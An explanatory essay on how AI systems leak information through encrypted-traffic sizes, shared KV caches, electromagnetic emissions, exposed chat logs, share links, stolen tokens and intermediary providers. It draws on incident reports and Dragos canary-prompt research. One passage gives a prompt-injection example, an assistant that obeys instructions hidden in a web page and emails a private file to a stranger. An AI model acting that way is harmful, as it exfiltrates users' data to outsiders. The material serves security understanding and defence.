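# Information hazards from AI systems: how logs, outputs and side channels leak

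## What counts as a trace, a leak and an information hazard

An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads, or may spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways knowledge can hurt people, from weapon blueprints to embarrassing facts. The usual AI example is a chatbot that explains something dangerous to a user, but an AI system also produces information simply by running. Its operator stores conversations. Its answers are evidence about the model that wrote them, and sometimes about other people. An outsider can measure the size and timing of the data packets it sends over the network, and its chips give off electromagnetic signals that vary with the work they are doing.

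A trace is anything observable that an AI system produces while it works, whether or not anyone intended it. Most traces are harmless most of the time. The danger depends on who can see a trace and what they can infer from it, so it helps to know where in the system each trace arises.

### From the keyboard to the log

Suppose a woman asks a chat app about a lump in her breast. Before sending her question, the app encrypts it with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic. The app and the server agree on a secret key, and anyone without that key can't read what they then send each other. This is called encryption in transit, and it protects the question only while it travels between the app and the server.

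A network observer is anyone who carries the traffic or can tap it. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give internet providers, government agencies and somebody on the same coffee-shop Wi-Fi as examples. Such an observer cannot read the question, but can usually see which service the woman is using, when each packet passes and how large it is. The size survives because modern encryption adds only a small constant C to the length of whatever it scrambles:

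size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Encrypted traffic can reveal the length of a message without anyone breaking the cipher. Rescorla states in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current text of the standard, from July 2026, that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". Applications may add padding, dummy bytes that make a short message look longer, but Rescorla warns that robust protection through padding will probably slow the connection and increase traffic.

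TLS also protects a message only between its two endpoints, and the receiving endpoint is often not the company that runs the model. The chat app may belong to a small firm that rents its model from an inference provider, a company that runs models and answers requests, often for other companies' customers. A routing service may sit between the two. Each intermediary that decrypts the question holds it as plain text before encrypting it again and passing it on. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gives a rule that applies to such chains. If a program that must not leak calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be held to the same restrictions.

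The provider's software queues the question and splits it into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the processing that follows into two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces one token at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until it generates a special token that marks the end. How long the woman waits for the first word depends partly on how many other people are asking questions, so even an ordinary user can learn a little about the load on the system by timing the wait.

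To choose each token, the model has to look back at all the earlier ones. Working everything out again at every step would be very wasteful, so the system keeps its intermediate results in memory. For every token, each layer of the model stores lists of numbers that engineers call keys and values, and the whole store is the KV cache. With the cache in place, as *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) explains, the system need only calculate the entries for the newest token. The saving has a price in memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, put the size of the cache for one request at

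2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units within a layer that look back over the text), D the length of each head's list, S the number of tokens and b the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because keys and values take up separate space. A model with 80 layers, 8 heads and lists of 128 numbers, at two bytes each, needs about 320 KiB for every token. At a length of 128K tokens, roughly a long book, that comes to 40 GiB for a single user.

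Providers therefore have good reason to keep the cache. Li and colleagues describe how it used to be deleted when a request ended but is now often kept, so that two requests with the same opening text can share the stored results and skip part of the prefill. This sharing can expose a request to other tenants, the customers whose requests run on the same machines, even if they have no access to the network or the log. If a tenant sends a prompt whose opening is already in a shared cache, the answer starts sooner, and the tenant can conclude that somebody sent that text recently. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work that inferred other users' inputs this way. A tenant on the same graphics chip (GPU) may not even have to send a prompt. *SparLeak* (2026) used patterns of memory access to infer attributes of other people's queries and to recover tokens.

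Circuits also emit electromagnetic signals as they switch, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports extracting output tokens and user prompts from those signals. The attack required being close to the device, which is much easier with an edge model because it runs on local hardware rather than in a distant data centre.

Many services then stream the answer back to the user, sending it piece by piece as the model generates it, because most people dislike waiting at a blank screen. Streaming replaces one large transmission with many small ones, each with its own size and arrival time. If a service sent every word separately, the packet containing "chemotherapy" would be ten bytes longer than the packet containing "no", whether or not the packets were encrypted.

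A user who sees only what she typed and what came back is also an observer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls her a "black-box prompt user". She may know which family of model is answering, but she doesn't have its hidden instructions or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An operator may want to keep both confidential, but every answer gives the user some evidence about them.

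The last trace is the log entry. The service's operator commonly records the question and answer with the time and account, for billing, debugging or catching abuse. Packets and electromagnetic signals disappear at once unless someone captures them, and the system clears a cache entry when it needs the space, but the log entry remains, with the question and answer in plain language next to the account name.

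All these points of observation belong to the system's *attack surface*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as the points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. A person can obtain data just by watching, without the breaking in that the word "attack" suggests.

### Hazards, secrets, breaches and falsehoods

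A packet's size is a physical fact that becomes part of an information hazard only if somebody could draw a true conclusion from it and that conclusion could lead to harm.

A secret is information that somebody keeps from others. Many secrets would hurt nobody if they came out. Information can also be hazardous without being secret, and Bostrom counts as information hazards cases where a writer merely draws attention to something already published.

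A data breach is an event in which an unauthorised person gets hold of data, whereas an information hazard is a risk that exists before any breach and may exist where none ever happens. Bostrom imagines a privacy advocate who objects to a government database partly because hackers might get in, and partly because it might "perform to specification" and help the state watch its citizens. In the second case, everyone who reads the database has permission to do so, just as an operator's staff have permission to read its log.

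Bostrom limits information hazards to true information, which excludes misinformation. A chatbot creates an information hazard if it repeats a genuine criminal record from a stranger's uploaded file. If it invents a criminal record for a real person, the damage may be serious, but it is of a different kind.

Whether information is a hazard also depends on whose point of view you take. Bostrom notes that when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, this may be good overall but still a hazard for the criminal. The same is true of a log of a fraudster's prompts. Arguments about logging tend to go wrong when people discuss "the risk" without saying who faces it.

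The definition is awkwardly broad, since almost any true record could harm somebody somehow. In a guide to Bostrom's concept, the research organisation Convergence Analysis therefore asks for a specific reason to expect harm, though the harm may be minor and need not have occurred yet. Where there is only a general feeling that something might go wrong, the guide recommends "potential information hazard", to avoid applying the full label to, for example, all biological research. Requiring a specific reason seems a sensible threshold for AI traces, since most of them are mundane.

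### Four words for information getting out

A leak happens when information reaches somebody who should not have it, by any route and whether or not anybody intended it. Lampson's paper is about services that leak a customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson compared this with a service that does its job badly, which leaves the customer with wrong results to complain about. A leak generally leaves no sign that anything has happened, which is one reason why AI systems have probably leaked more often than the record shows.

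A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or size, from which an observer can infer protected information. NIST's *side channel* entry describes an attacker who watches "non-functional characteristics" of a program, for instance how long it runs, or physical effects such as power use. The idea was originally narrower, and NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry confines it to physical cryptosystems, the devices that do encryption. The broader wording comes from a NIST (2025) report on attacks against machine learning. For chatbots, *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) groups the known side-channel attacks by what the attacker measures: generation speed, cache behaviour, or packet timing and length.

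A covert channel has a willing sender. Under the definition in NIST's *covert channel* entry, two cooperating entities use it to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. Lampson introduced the term for channels not designed to carry information, such as a program's effect on the machine's load. A service could alternate between heavy and light computing, and a partner elsewhere on the machine could read the pattern from how much the machine slowed down. Lampson distinguished covert channels from leaks through stored files and through legitimate channels, such as the bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the service can encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. Later writers have mostly counted storage channels as covert too.

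The same physical effect can be a side channel or a covert channel. If a tenant notices that responses have slowed down and infers that a neighbour is processing a very long prompt, the slowdown is a side channel. It is a covert channel if a compromised program run by the neighbour slows responses on purpose, in a rhythm the tenant knows how to decode. NIST's *covert timing channel* entry describes this second arrangement. An engineer who looked only at the response times might not be able to tell the two apart.

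Exfiltration is moving data out of a system deliberately and without permission. Official usage is looser. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, borrows NIST's phrase "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", which could include accidents, and NIST's entry on side channels describes attackers using them to "exfiltrate" secrets. The stricter sense is more useful because it requires a deliberate act inside the system. An employee who copies a database is exfiltrating data, and so is an AI assistant that follows instructions hidden in a web page and emails a private file to a stranger. The hidden instruction is not an information hazard, since Bostrom excludes speech that does harm by being a command, but the file's contents may well be one. Exfiltration may use a covert channel or an ordinary email.

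### Where the definitions strain

Some traces are hard to classify. Suppose a customer asks a company's public chatbot why refunds are late, and it replies that the only payroll clerk in the Leeds office is on medical leave until March. The reply names nobody, and a stranger would learn only why refunds are late, but a neighbour who knows who does payroll in Leeds would also learn something about that person's health.

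The neighbour used the plain content of the answer, so this is not a side channel, and nobody exfiltrated anything. The answer is a leak to the neighbour but not to the stranger, though both read the same words. Whether an answer leaks therefore depends on who reads it and what that reader already knows. An operator who checks each answer on its own for names and numbers will let this one through. The information hazard is small but real, and it existed before the neighbour read the reply.

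A ten-byte difference in packet length means nothing to a person watching the traffic, but packet lengths can reveal a conversation's topic to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to distinguish encrypted conversations about one chosen topic from thousands of unrelated ones, and for most of the 28 models they tested, this worked very well. It is probably best to say that the leak occurs when somebody draws the inference, though one could also date it to when the packets were sent or when the classifier was built. The hazard probably begins when the packets cross the network, because an eavesdropper can store traffic that is useless today and run a newer classifier on it later, so a trace can become more dangerous without changing.

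Classifiers also make mistakes. If police watch for a forbidden topic and the classifier flags someone who never raised it, the case falls outside Bostrom's definition because the information is false. That person can still be harmed, so any estimate of the harm from traffic analysis has to include people who are wrongly flagged.

A log that nobody has read has leaked nothing by the account above, but it is still an information hazard, because the definition includes information that *may* spread. Bostrom gives a similar example, in which a twenty-first-century Stalin's security service can search old emails and search-engine queries, many of them written before the tyrant came to power, when people saw no need to be careful. Even if the operator that stored the text was trustworthy, later owners of the data may not be. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a good government could put the same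 records to good use, so knowing that a log is a hazard is not enough to decide whether to keep it.

Lampson reached a similar conclusion from engineering. The first leak he lists is a service with memory, which collects a customer's data and keeps it until the service's owner asks for it. His first condition for preventing leaks is that a service keep no data from one call to the next. A chat service that keeps logs fails that condition by design. The operator often can't know that nobody has read a log, since someone may read it without leaving a mark, and recording who opens it creates another log.

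Convergence Analysis's threshold helps somewhat here. A log full of requests for rhymes is at most a potential hazard, while one that contains medical questions or passwords gives a specific reason to expect harm. An operator of any size can assume that its log contains both medical questions and passwords.

### What to ask of every channel

Researchers who study these channels assume different attacker positions and measure success in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) proposes that every evaluation should record the system under attack, the attacker's position, what the attacker observes and already knows, the attacker's budget, the test texts, the measured outcome and the controls. For most purposes, four questions are enough: what needs protecting, who is observing, what that observer can infer, and what resources the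 inference requires.

How serious a leak appears can depend heavily on what the attacker can see and how success is measured. Politis and Pappas ran their main experiment on split learning, in which a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the intermediate numbers, instead of the text, to a server that runs the rest. They tested GPT-2, a small and now old model, on passages of 32 tokens. An attacker who saw only the numbers going to the server reconstructed 94.20% of the tokens and 13.71% of the passages in full. Access to the correction signals that the server sends back during training raised the share of tokens by about three percentage points, to 97.38%, but nearly tripled the share of complete passages, to 37.77%. When the attacker also had the user's own trained version of the first layers, and not just the public one, the share of complete passages rose to 58.55%.

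Whether a defence is adequate also depends on what needs protecting. One defence in the same study blended each message with a decoy and held the share of perfectly recovered passages to 1.48% or less, but attackers still recovered between 48% and 66% of the personal names. That might be acceptable to someone who wants to keep the exact text of a contract private, but it should not be acceptable to a hospital that needs to protect its patients' names.

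An inference also has to be more accurate than a guess. Using a simpler attack, Politis and Pappas recovered similar shares of the tokens in computer code (64.94%) and Wikipedia text (63.25%). But always guessing the single most common token would get 20.31% of the code right and only 2.64% of the Wikipedia text, so the attack revealed considerably more about the Wikipedia text. For the same reason, Politis and Pappas accept a defence only if a matching test without it shows that the attack had something to recover. Otherwise a defence can look effective against an attack that would have failed anyway.

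The resources needed to obtain the information are the hardest of the four to put on one scale, because they differ in kind. An eavesdropper needs a position on the network and a labelled collection of earlier traffic to learn from packet sizes. The electromagnetic attack requires being close to the device, and *SparLeak* requires a share of the victim's GPU. The operator, or anyone who finds the database open, can read a stored conversation with almost no effort and without having to infer anything.

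## Stored conversations and how they became public

A chat service usually stores much more than the question and the answer. In October 2026, researchers at the security news site Cybernews found more than 144,000 chat logs in an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a company that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude and other models. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the logs held prompts, responses, model names, timestamps, token costs and other metadata. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the app Chat & Ask AI stored each user's complete history and settings, including the name the user had given the chatbot. Vyro AI, which makes image and chat apps, also logged access tokens, the strings of characters that keep a user logged in.

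Stored chatbot conversations tend to reveal more than a search history does. A search query is usually a few words long and leaves out the reason for it. Somebody who would type "custody rules" into a search engine may paste a solicitor's whole letter into a chatbot, names included, and then answer its follow-up questions. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues found identifying details even in requests for translation and help with code, where people might not expect them. They also found users describing their sexual preferences and drug use. A filter that looks only for names and phone numbers would miss those descriptions, and the account data stored with them may identify the user.

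Conversations have become public because operators left storage open, share buttons created public web pages, software faults showed one user's data to another, or attackers broke in.

### Storage left open

Open storage accounts for most of the known incidents, and the people who found it generally didn't have to break anything.

In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just become famous for its R1 model. Within minutes its researchers found a database that required no password (also reported by Fortune, 2025). One table held over a million log entries dating back to 6 January, with chat messages and API keys (passwords for programs) in plain text. The number of entries is a poor guide to how many people were affected, because a log entry is not a conversation and the entries covered only about three weeks.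 Any visitor had full control of the database, so an intruder could probably have changed or deleted records as well as read them. Wiz says its researchers ran no queries more intrusive than listing what was there. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and Wiz described no misuse.

The size of a log can understate how much data was exposed. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) relays the account of a researcher who found a database that Vyro AI had left open. It held 116 GB of user logs from three apps, one of which had over 10 million downloads on Google Play. The database kept only two to seven days of entries, but it received new ones in real time. Search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices had first listed it in mid-February, months before the report in September. Anyone who found it in the spring and returned every few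 days could have collected far more than 116 GB, though nobody has shown that this happened.

Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files at 302.ai, totalling 22.72 terabytes, but less than 1% of the files were chat logs. Images, video and audio made up about 98% of the volume. Some of the chat logs contained dates of birth and home addresses. Others came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, and the manufacturer's customers may never have heard of 302.ai. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai.

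Codeway, the maker of Chat & Ask AI, had misconfigured the app's storage on Google's Firebase platform, so almost anyone could be treated as an authorised user. The researcher who found the leak, who goes by Harry, reported access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and extracted a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. Some of the messages were about suicide. The sample averages about 17 messages per user and the reported total about 12, which makes the total believable but doesn't prove it. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives a different count, from the research group CovertLabs, of 406 million records from more than 18 million users. A record isn't necessarily a message, but the user counts differ enough that both are best treated as rough.

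Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026, and the company fixed all its apps within hours, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Harry then scanned 200 iOS apps and found the same fault in 103 of them. CovertLabs reported leaks in 196 of 198 apps, most of them AI apps. These rates depend heavily on which apps someone scans, but the mistake is clearly common. The toy company Bondu made a similar mistake by letting anyone with a Gmail account into a web portal that held over 50,000 children's chat logs, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026).

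Chat & Ask AI and 302.ai are intermediaries that pass requests to other companies' models. *That AI you confide in may be an open book*, an audit of companion apps by the security vendor Oversecured, found vulnerabilities only in this "wrapper" layer, where the app's developer handles logins and storage. Users who trust an app because they trust the model's maker may therefore be overlooking the company that stores their conversations. But model makers can expose data too, as DeepSeek did when it left its own database open.

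Criminals also expose their AI conversations by mistake. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security firm SOCRadar found the messages on seven exposed servers linked to gangs that extort money by locking their victims' files. The exposure was a hazard for the gangs but probably benefited everyone else.

### Could be read, or was read

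Strangers can read the conversations in an open database, but proving that anyone did requires either the server's access records, which outside researchers normally can't see, or a copy of the data that turns up elsewhere. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded the 302.ai files. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if Cybernews had checked complete access records.

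Harry, who found the exposed Chat & Ask AI database and extracted a million private messages from it, is the only outsider confirmed to have obtained its conversations. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* notes that it is hard to establish whether anyone else did, because the database may have been open for a long time before the fix. At the Chinese AI company MiniMax, by contrast, unidentified parties accessed confidential user data that the company's cloud infrastructure had exposed, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

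In most cases, the best available clues to whether anyone copied exposed data are how long the storage stayed open and how easy it was to find. The chatbot builder WotNot took over two months to close a store of 346,381 files, including passports and medical records, after researchers first alerted it, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online*. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* describes an unprotected server with data from over 400,000 users of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Device search engines had listed the server before it went offline, and Fox News reported that experts were still unsure whether criminals had reached it. It seems reasonable to suspect copying more strongly in cases like these than where a researcher found the storage early and the operator closed it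 the same day, but these clues don't establish that anyone copied the data.

### Conversations that users shared

A share button puts a conversation on a web page with its own address, so that the user can send it to a friend. If search engines can reach the page, they may list it in their results, where anyone can find it.

More than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, became public. Forbes first reported the exposure. Whenever someone pressed the share button, Grok's website published the conversation and left it open to search engines without warning the user (Nolan, 2025, *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*). The pages included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Two users whom Forbes contacted had not known that their chats were public.

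OpenAI had been more careful, requiring ChatGPT users to opt in and telling them that their chats could appear in search results, but Google still indexed over 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal. OpenAI withdrew the option, saying it created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". Google had already removed chats with its earlier chatbot, Bard, from search results in 2023. Meta was still allowing search engines to index shared chats when Nolan wrote.

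Shared chats could also be found outside Google's results, so the difference between 4,500 and 370,000 does not show that OpenAI's warning worked. In the same month, August 2025, academic researchers collected 102,683 links to shared ChatGPT conversations from search indexes and web archives. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes how another researcher found shared chats on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. Removing a page from Google's results does not delete these archived copies.

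There is less doubt that outsiders obtained conversations exposed through shared links. Search engines and archives copied them automatically, and reporters and researchers read some of them, though any particular conversation may never have had a human reader. Nolan describes a rather mundane form of exploitation, in which marketers discussed writing fake Grok chats that mentioned their products and sharing them to improve their search rankings. This would misuse Grok's public pages without using anyone's private information.

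### What 100,000 shared conversations contained

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) draws on links to conversations with ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The researchers began with 123,961 links, retrieved 102,627 conversations and analysed 100,342 of them, including 87,035 from ChatGPT. They kept only what users had written, and a program replaced recognisable items such as email addresses with coded placeholders. A language model running on the researchers' own machine then looked for disclosures that depend on context, such as a job title that identifies someone when combined with a town, and rated the risk.

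The model flagged private data in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. That average mostly reflects ChatGPT conversations. The platform totals imply rates of about 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot, which supplied only 2,571 conversations. Location was the largest category of disclosure, at about 39%, followed by personal details such as names and jobs, at 25%. Health accounted for 3.6%, and passwords, keys and tokens for 2.8%.

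Mollaeefar and colleagues classed 20.6% of the 9,623 individual findings as high risk and 2.6% as critical. Under their rules, a question about the format of a US Social Security number counts as high risk even if the user discloses no number. A critical rating requires the actual value, so the 247 critical findings are stronger evidence of actual disclosure.

Of the 2,036 conversations longer than about 15,000 characters, 20% had at least one disclosure, roughly two and a half times the rate for shorter ones. Within those long conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter and only 12.6% in the first. People may relax as a conversation goes on, or they may give background early and need to supply specifics later to get a useful answer. Mollaeefar and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

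They regard 8.1% as a lower bound, because people had considered these conversations fit to share and because the analysis left out replies and uploaded files. The argument about sharing is plausible, but the detector's errors make the number unreliable. Three privacy experts checked 200 conversations by hand. The detector missed 31 of the 100 in which the experts found private data, and raised 14 false alarms among the other 100. A false-alarm rate of 14% across the whole collection would produce more flags than the study recorded in total. The test sample, in which half the conversations had disclosures, was therefore evidently not typical, and its error rates can't simply be applied to the rest. The detector also reported location about twice as often as the experts did on average, so location's large share is probably inflated. The study shows that thousands of people published something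 private by pressing a share button, but it is less clear whether the true rate is 5% or 15%.

### Faults and break-ins

ChatGPT's best-known early leak came from a fault in shared software. OpenAI explained in March 2023 that its servers reused connections to a temporary data store for different users. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its reply could stay in the connection and be returned for the next request. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data had the expected format and the service showed it to the next user as their own.

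In this case, some users did see the titles of other people's chats. During a nine-hour window, the fault may also have exposed payment details, but not full card numbers, of 1.2% of active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI believed that extremely few subscribers had their data seen by anyone else. It could search its own logs, which outside researchers can't do, but it was also judging its own mistake.

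In early 2025 someone calling themselves Gloomer posted what they described as 34 million lines of conversation and 30,000 users' email addresses stolen from OmniGPT, another intermediary. SiliconANGLE's *AI aggregator OmniGPT reportedly breached, leaking sensitive user data online* (2025) notes that the data included links to documents on OmniGPT's servers, which suggests that it was genuine. The company had not commented, and nobody had disclosed how the thief got in. NHIMG, a group that tracks leaked credentials, gives the asking price as US$100, so if the data was real, almost anyone could have bought the conversations.

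### How a leaked token becomes a stolen account

The tokens in Vyro AI's logs made that exposure more serious than if it had included only prompts. When a user logs in, the server checks the password and sends the app a token, which the app attaches to every later request in place of the password. Engineers call it a bearer token because it works for whoever holds it. If a service logs whole requests, it logs the tokens too, and anyone who reads the log while a token is still valid can act as that user.

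Vyro's logs went back a week at most. Because they were live, many of the tokens in them were probably still valid. According to Malwarebytes, an intruder with a token could have read the user's stored chats, seen the images the user had generated, and bought credits fraudulently.

Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* ("ChatGPT has become a corporate leak"), describes infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from infected computers. The stolen data included logins to AI services from 80,000 organisations, so a stranger can get into an account even if the operator's database was never exposed. Antipov warns that an ordinary password change may leave an intruder's open session running. The operator has to cancel the session token.

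Users also put secrets into the conversations themselves. A developer who asks a chatbot why a program won't connect may paste in the program's configuration, with a working key to the employer's database. Gloomer advertised the OmniGPT messages partly by pointing to such keys. Securing the chat service's storage doesn't disable a key that somebody has already copied. The employer has to replace it, and will probably do so only if told about the leak.

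## What the companies between user and model can read

A key pasted into a chatbot can reach a thief even if the chat service's storage is secure, because other companies often handle the prompt before it reaches a model.

The woman who asked a chat app about a lump in her breast has an agreement only with the app's maker. The maker may send her question to a router, a service that gives customers access to many models through one account and picks a provider for each request. The router may pass it to a reseller, which buys access to a model and sells it on. The reseller then sends the question to the inference provider whose machines run the model. The woman may never learn the other companies' names.

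Every company in this chain decrypts her question and can read all of it, mostly for ordinary reasons. A router has to see which model the customer wants, may have to reformat the request for the provider's software, and usually counts tokens to work out the bill. The answer comes back along the same route, so each company can read that too. Apps also tend to resend the earlier conversation with each new message, because the model keeps nothing between requests. A company that handles only the twentieth message will usually receive the previous nineteen as well.

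Routers are also attractive targets because of the keys they hold. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out that a single installation of LiteLLM, a program for routing requests, can hold the keys to every model provider it uses. An intruder there could read the prompts passing through and run up bills with all those providers.

### Two million prompts with bait in them

A customer can't look inside these companies, but can send them a canary token, a unique fake secret whose use reveals that someone read the text containing it. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each with its own canary tokens. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published on 19 November, Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), reported break-ins at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored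 zero data retention (ZDR) settings. ZDR is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request.

The tokens included web links, passwords and keys to cloud-computing accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts in which Dragos logged every action.

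If a random key appears in one prompt and nowhere else, anyone who tries it must have got it from that prompt. Dragos could match each attempt to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting, so a single use identified the route on which the key had leaked. Identifying the company responsible can take more work, since several companies may have handled the same prompt. Suppose a router forwards a thousand prompts to each of two providers, and strangers use only keys that went to the first provider. The router is then probably not the source of the leak, because it handled both sets.

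This reasoning depends on knowing who was on the route. Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes, partly by including image links that would reveal the address of any system that fetched them. Several hundred included a system it could not identify. Dragos also found a router quietly forwarding some traffic to a marketplace for AI access. The router's operator told Dragos the forwarding had stopped.

### Three break-ins

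Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July.

In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in only one request, so there is little doubt about where the theft happened. Some of the keys were in requests the provider had rejected before running any model. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's systems, but nobody has confirmed this.

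The attackers tried some of the keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched for more credentials, and tried to switch on AI models hosted by AWS and to add users to keep their access. Tens of thousands of requests to AWS used the keys. The accounts were empty, so this did no damage, but a working key from a real developer's prompt could have exposed an employer's files. KBY Technologies reports that someone on a single rented server used keys sent to one provider together with keys sent to another, so one attacker had apparently broken into both.

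The providers were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied the real requests too. That seems right, at least for the October windows, because an attacker who copied every bait request without knowing which ones were bait was probably copying everything.

### Readers who didn't need to break in

Some sellers on the marketplace offered models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and collected whatever passed through. Logging requests is a normal function of this kind of software, so a reseller needs no special skill to read customers' prompts. People on what looked like home internet connections opened the planted links and guessed at login pages by hand. One, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in one at a time to try to log in to a server as its administrator.

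Dragos also reported that, from July to October, a Chinese AI lab fetched the planted links in over half of the test prompts that reached its models. The share was about two-thirds even for requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR. Prompts sent to US hosting companies that resold the lab's models triggered the same fetching. Moore's report did not name the lab, but a week later, according to The News International, Dragos told Reuters it was MiniMax, whose exposure of user data was discussed earlier.

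MiniMax replied that its security system automatically opened links in requests from outside companies to check them for threats. It said it had deleted the links, ended the practice and found no evidence that full conversations had leaked. The explanation is plausible for some of what Dragos observed, because automatic link checking is common and a program can open a link without showing its text to anyone. But the secret links were opened two to three days after Dragos sent them, so somebody had stored at least the links for that long.

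A link posted in a group chat is harder to explain this way. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app owned by ByteDance. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it probably had a stored copy of the prompt. MiniMax did not comment on this, or on later attempts to download private code collections mentioned in prompts to its models.

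### What canary tokens can't show

A canary token can prove that somebody read a prompt only if that person uses it. A thief may copy a prompt and ignore the keys, perhaps because they want the business plan next to them. The three break-ins are therefore a minimum for the services Dragos tested, and the study doesn't measure what share of ordinary prompts strangers read. The bait may also have attracted more interest than most prompts would, since few people put working cloud keys in every message.

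The kinds of token also differ as evidence. If a link is fetched, a virus scanner may have opened it. A password typed by hand shows that a person saw the password, and an attempt to add new users to somebody else's cloud account is hard to explain innocently.

Dragos sells threat detection, incident response and security assessments, so it gains if customers worry about this kind of theft, which is a reason to want its evidence checked. Outsiders can't easily check the break-ins because Dragos has not named the three providers, which also affects what those providers' customers can do. However, OpenRouter, a large router that worked with Dragos on the findings, dropped some of its own suppliers because of them.

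### The replies

On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers after its own investigations. It also removed ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which particular providers offer particular models, and notified all customers who might be affected. Some endpoints lost their status only as a precaution, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter says the tests showed no breach of its own systems. It has not named the three providers it removed, and neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found to be breached.

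Atlas Cloud, a US provider, stopped passing requests to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had submitted as compromised. This was sensible advice whatever MiniMax's link checker had done, because replacing a key takes little effort and an attacker can try a stolen one within hours.

OpenRouter now plans to run its own canary tests continuously and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties. A provider will have to supply "appropriate assurances and validation" before its endpoint can regain ZDR status. The providers had already given assurances, so any improvement will depend largely on the validation.

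### A promise and evidence that it was kept

When a customer marks a request ZDR, the provider still has to read it to answer it. ZDR only limits what the provider keeps afterwards, so it doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. As Moore put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Some of the prompts stolen in the two smaller breaches had been marked ZDR.

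A ZDR promise also covers only the company that makes it. If a provider deletes everything but a reseller in front of it logs every request, the provider has kept its promise and the reseller still has the prompt. The app's maker may also have promised ZDR to its own customers. Sharma (2026) argues in *Zero Should Mean Zero in ZDR* that companies selling AI products remain responsible for that promise even if the model companies behind them break theirs. Sharma runs Skyflow, a data-protection business with an interest in the question, but the argument seems sound, since a hospital that bought a ZDR service is unlikely to care which supplier kept its data.

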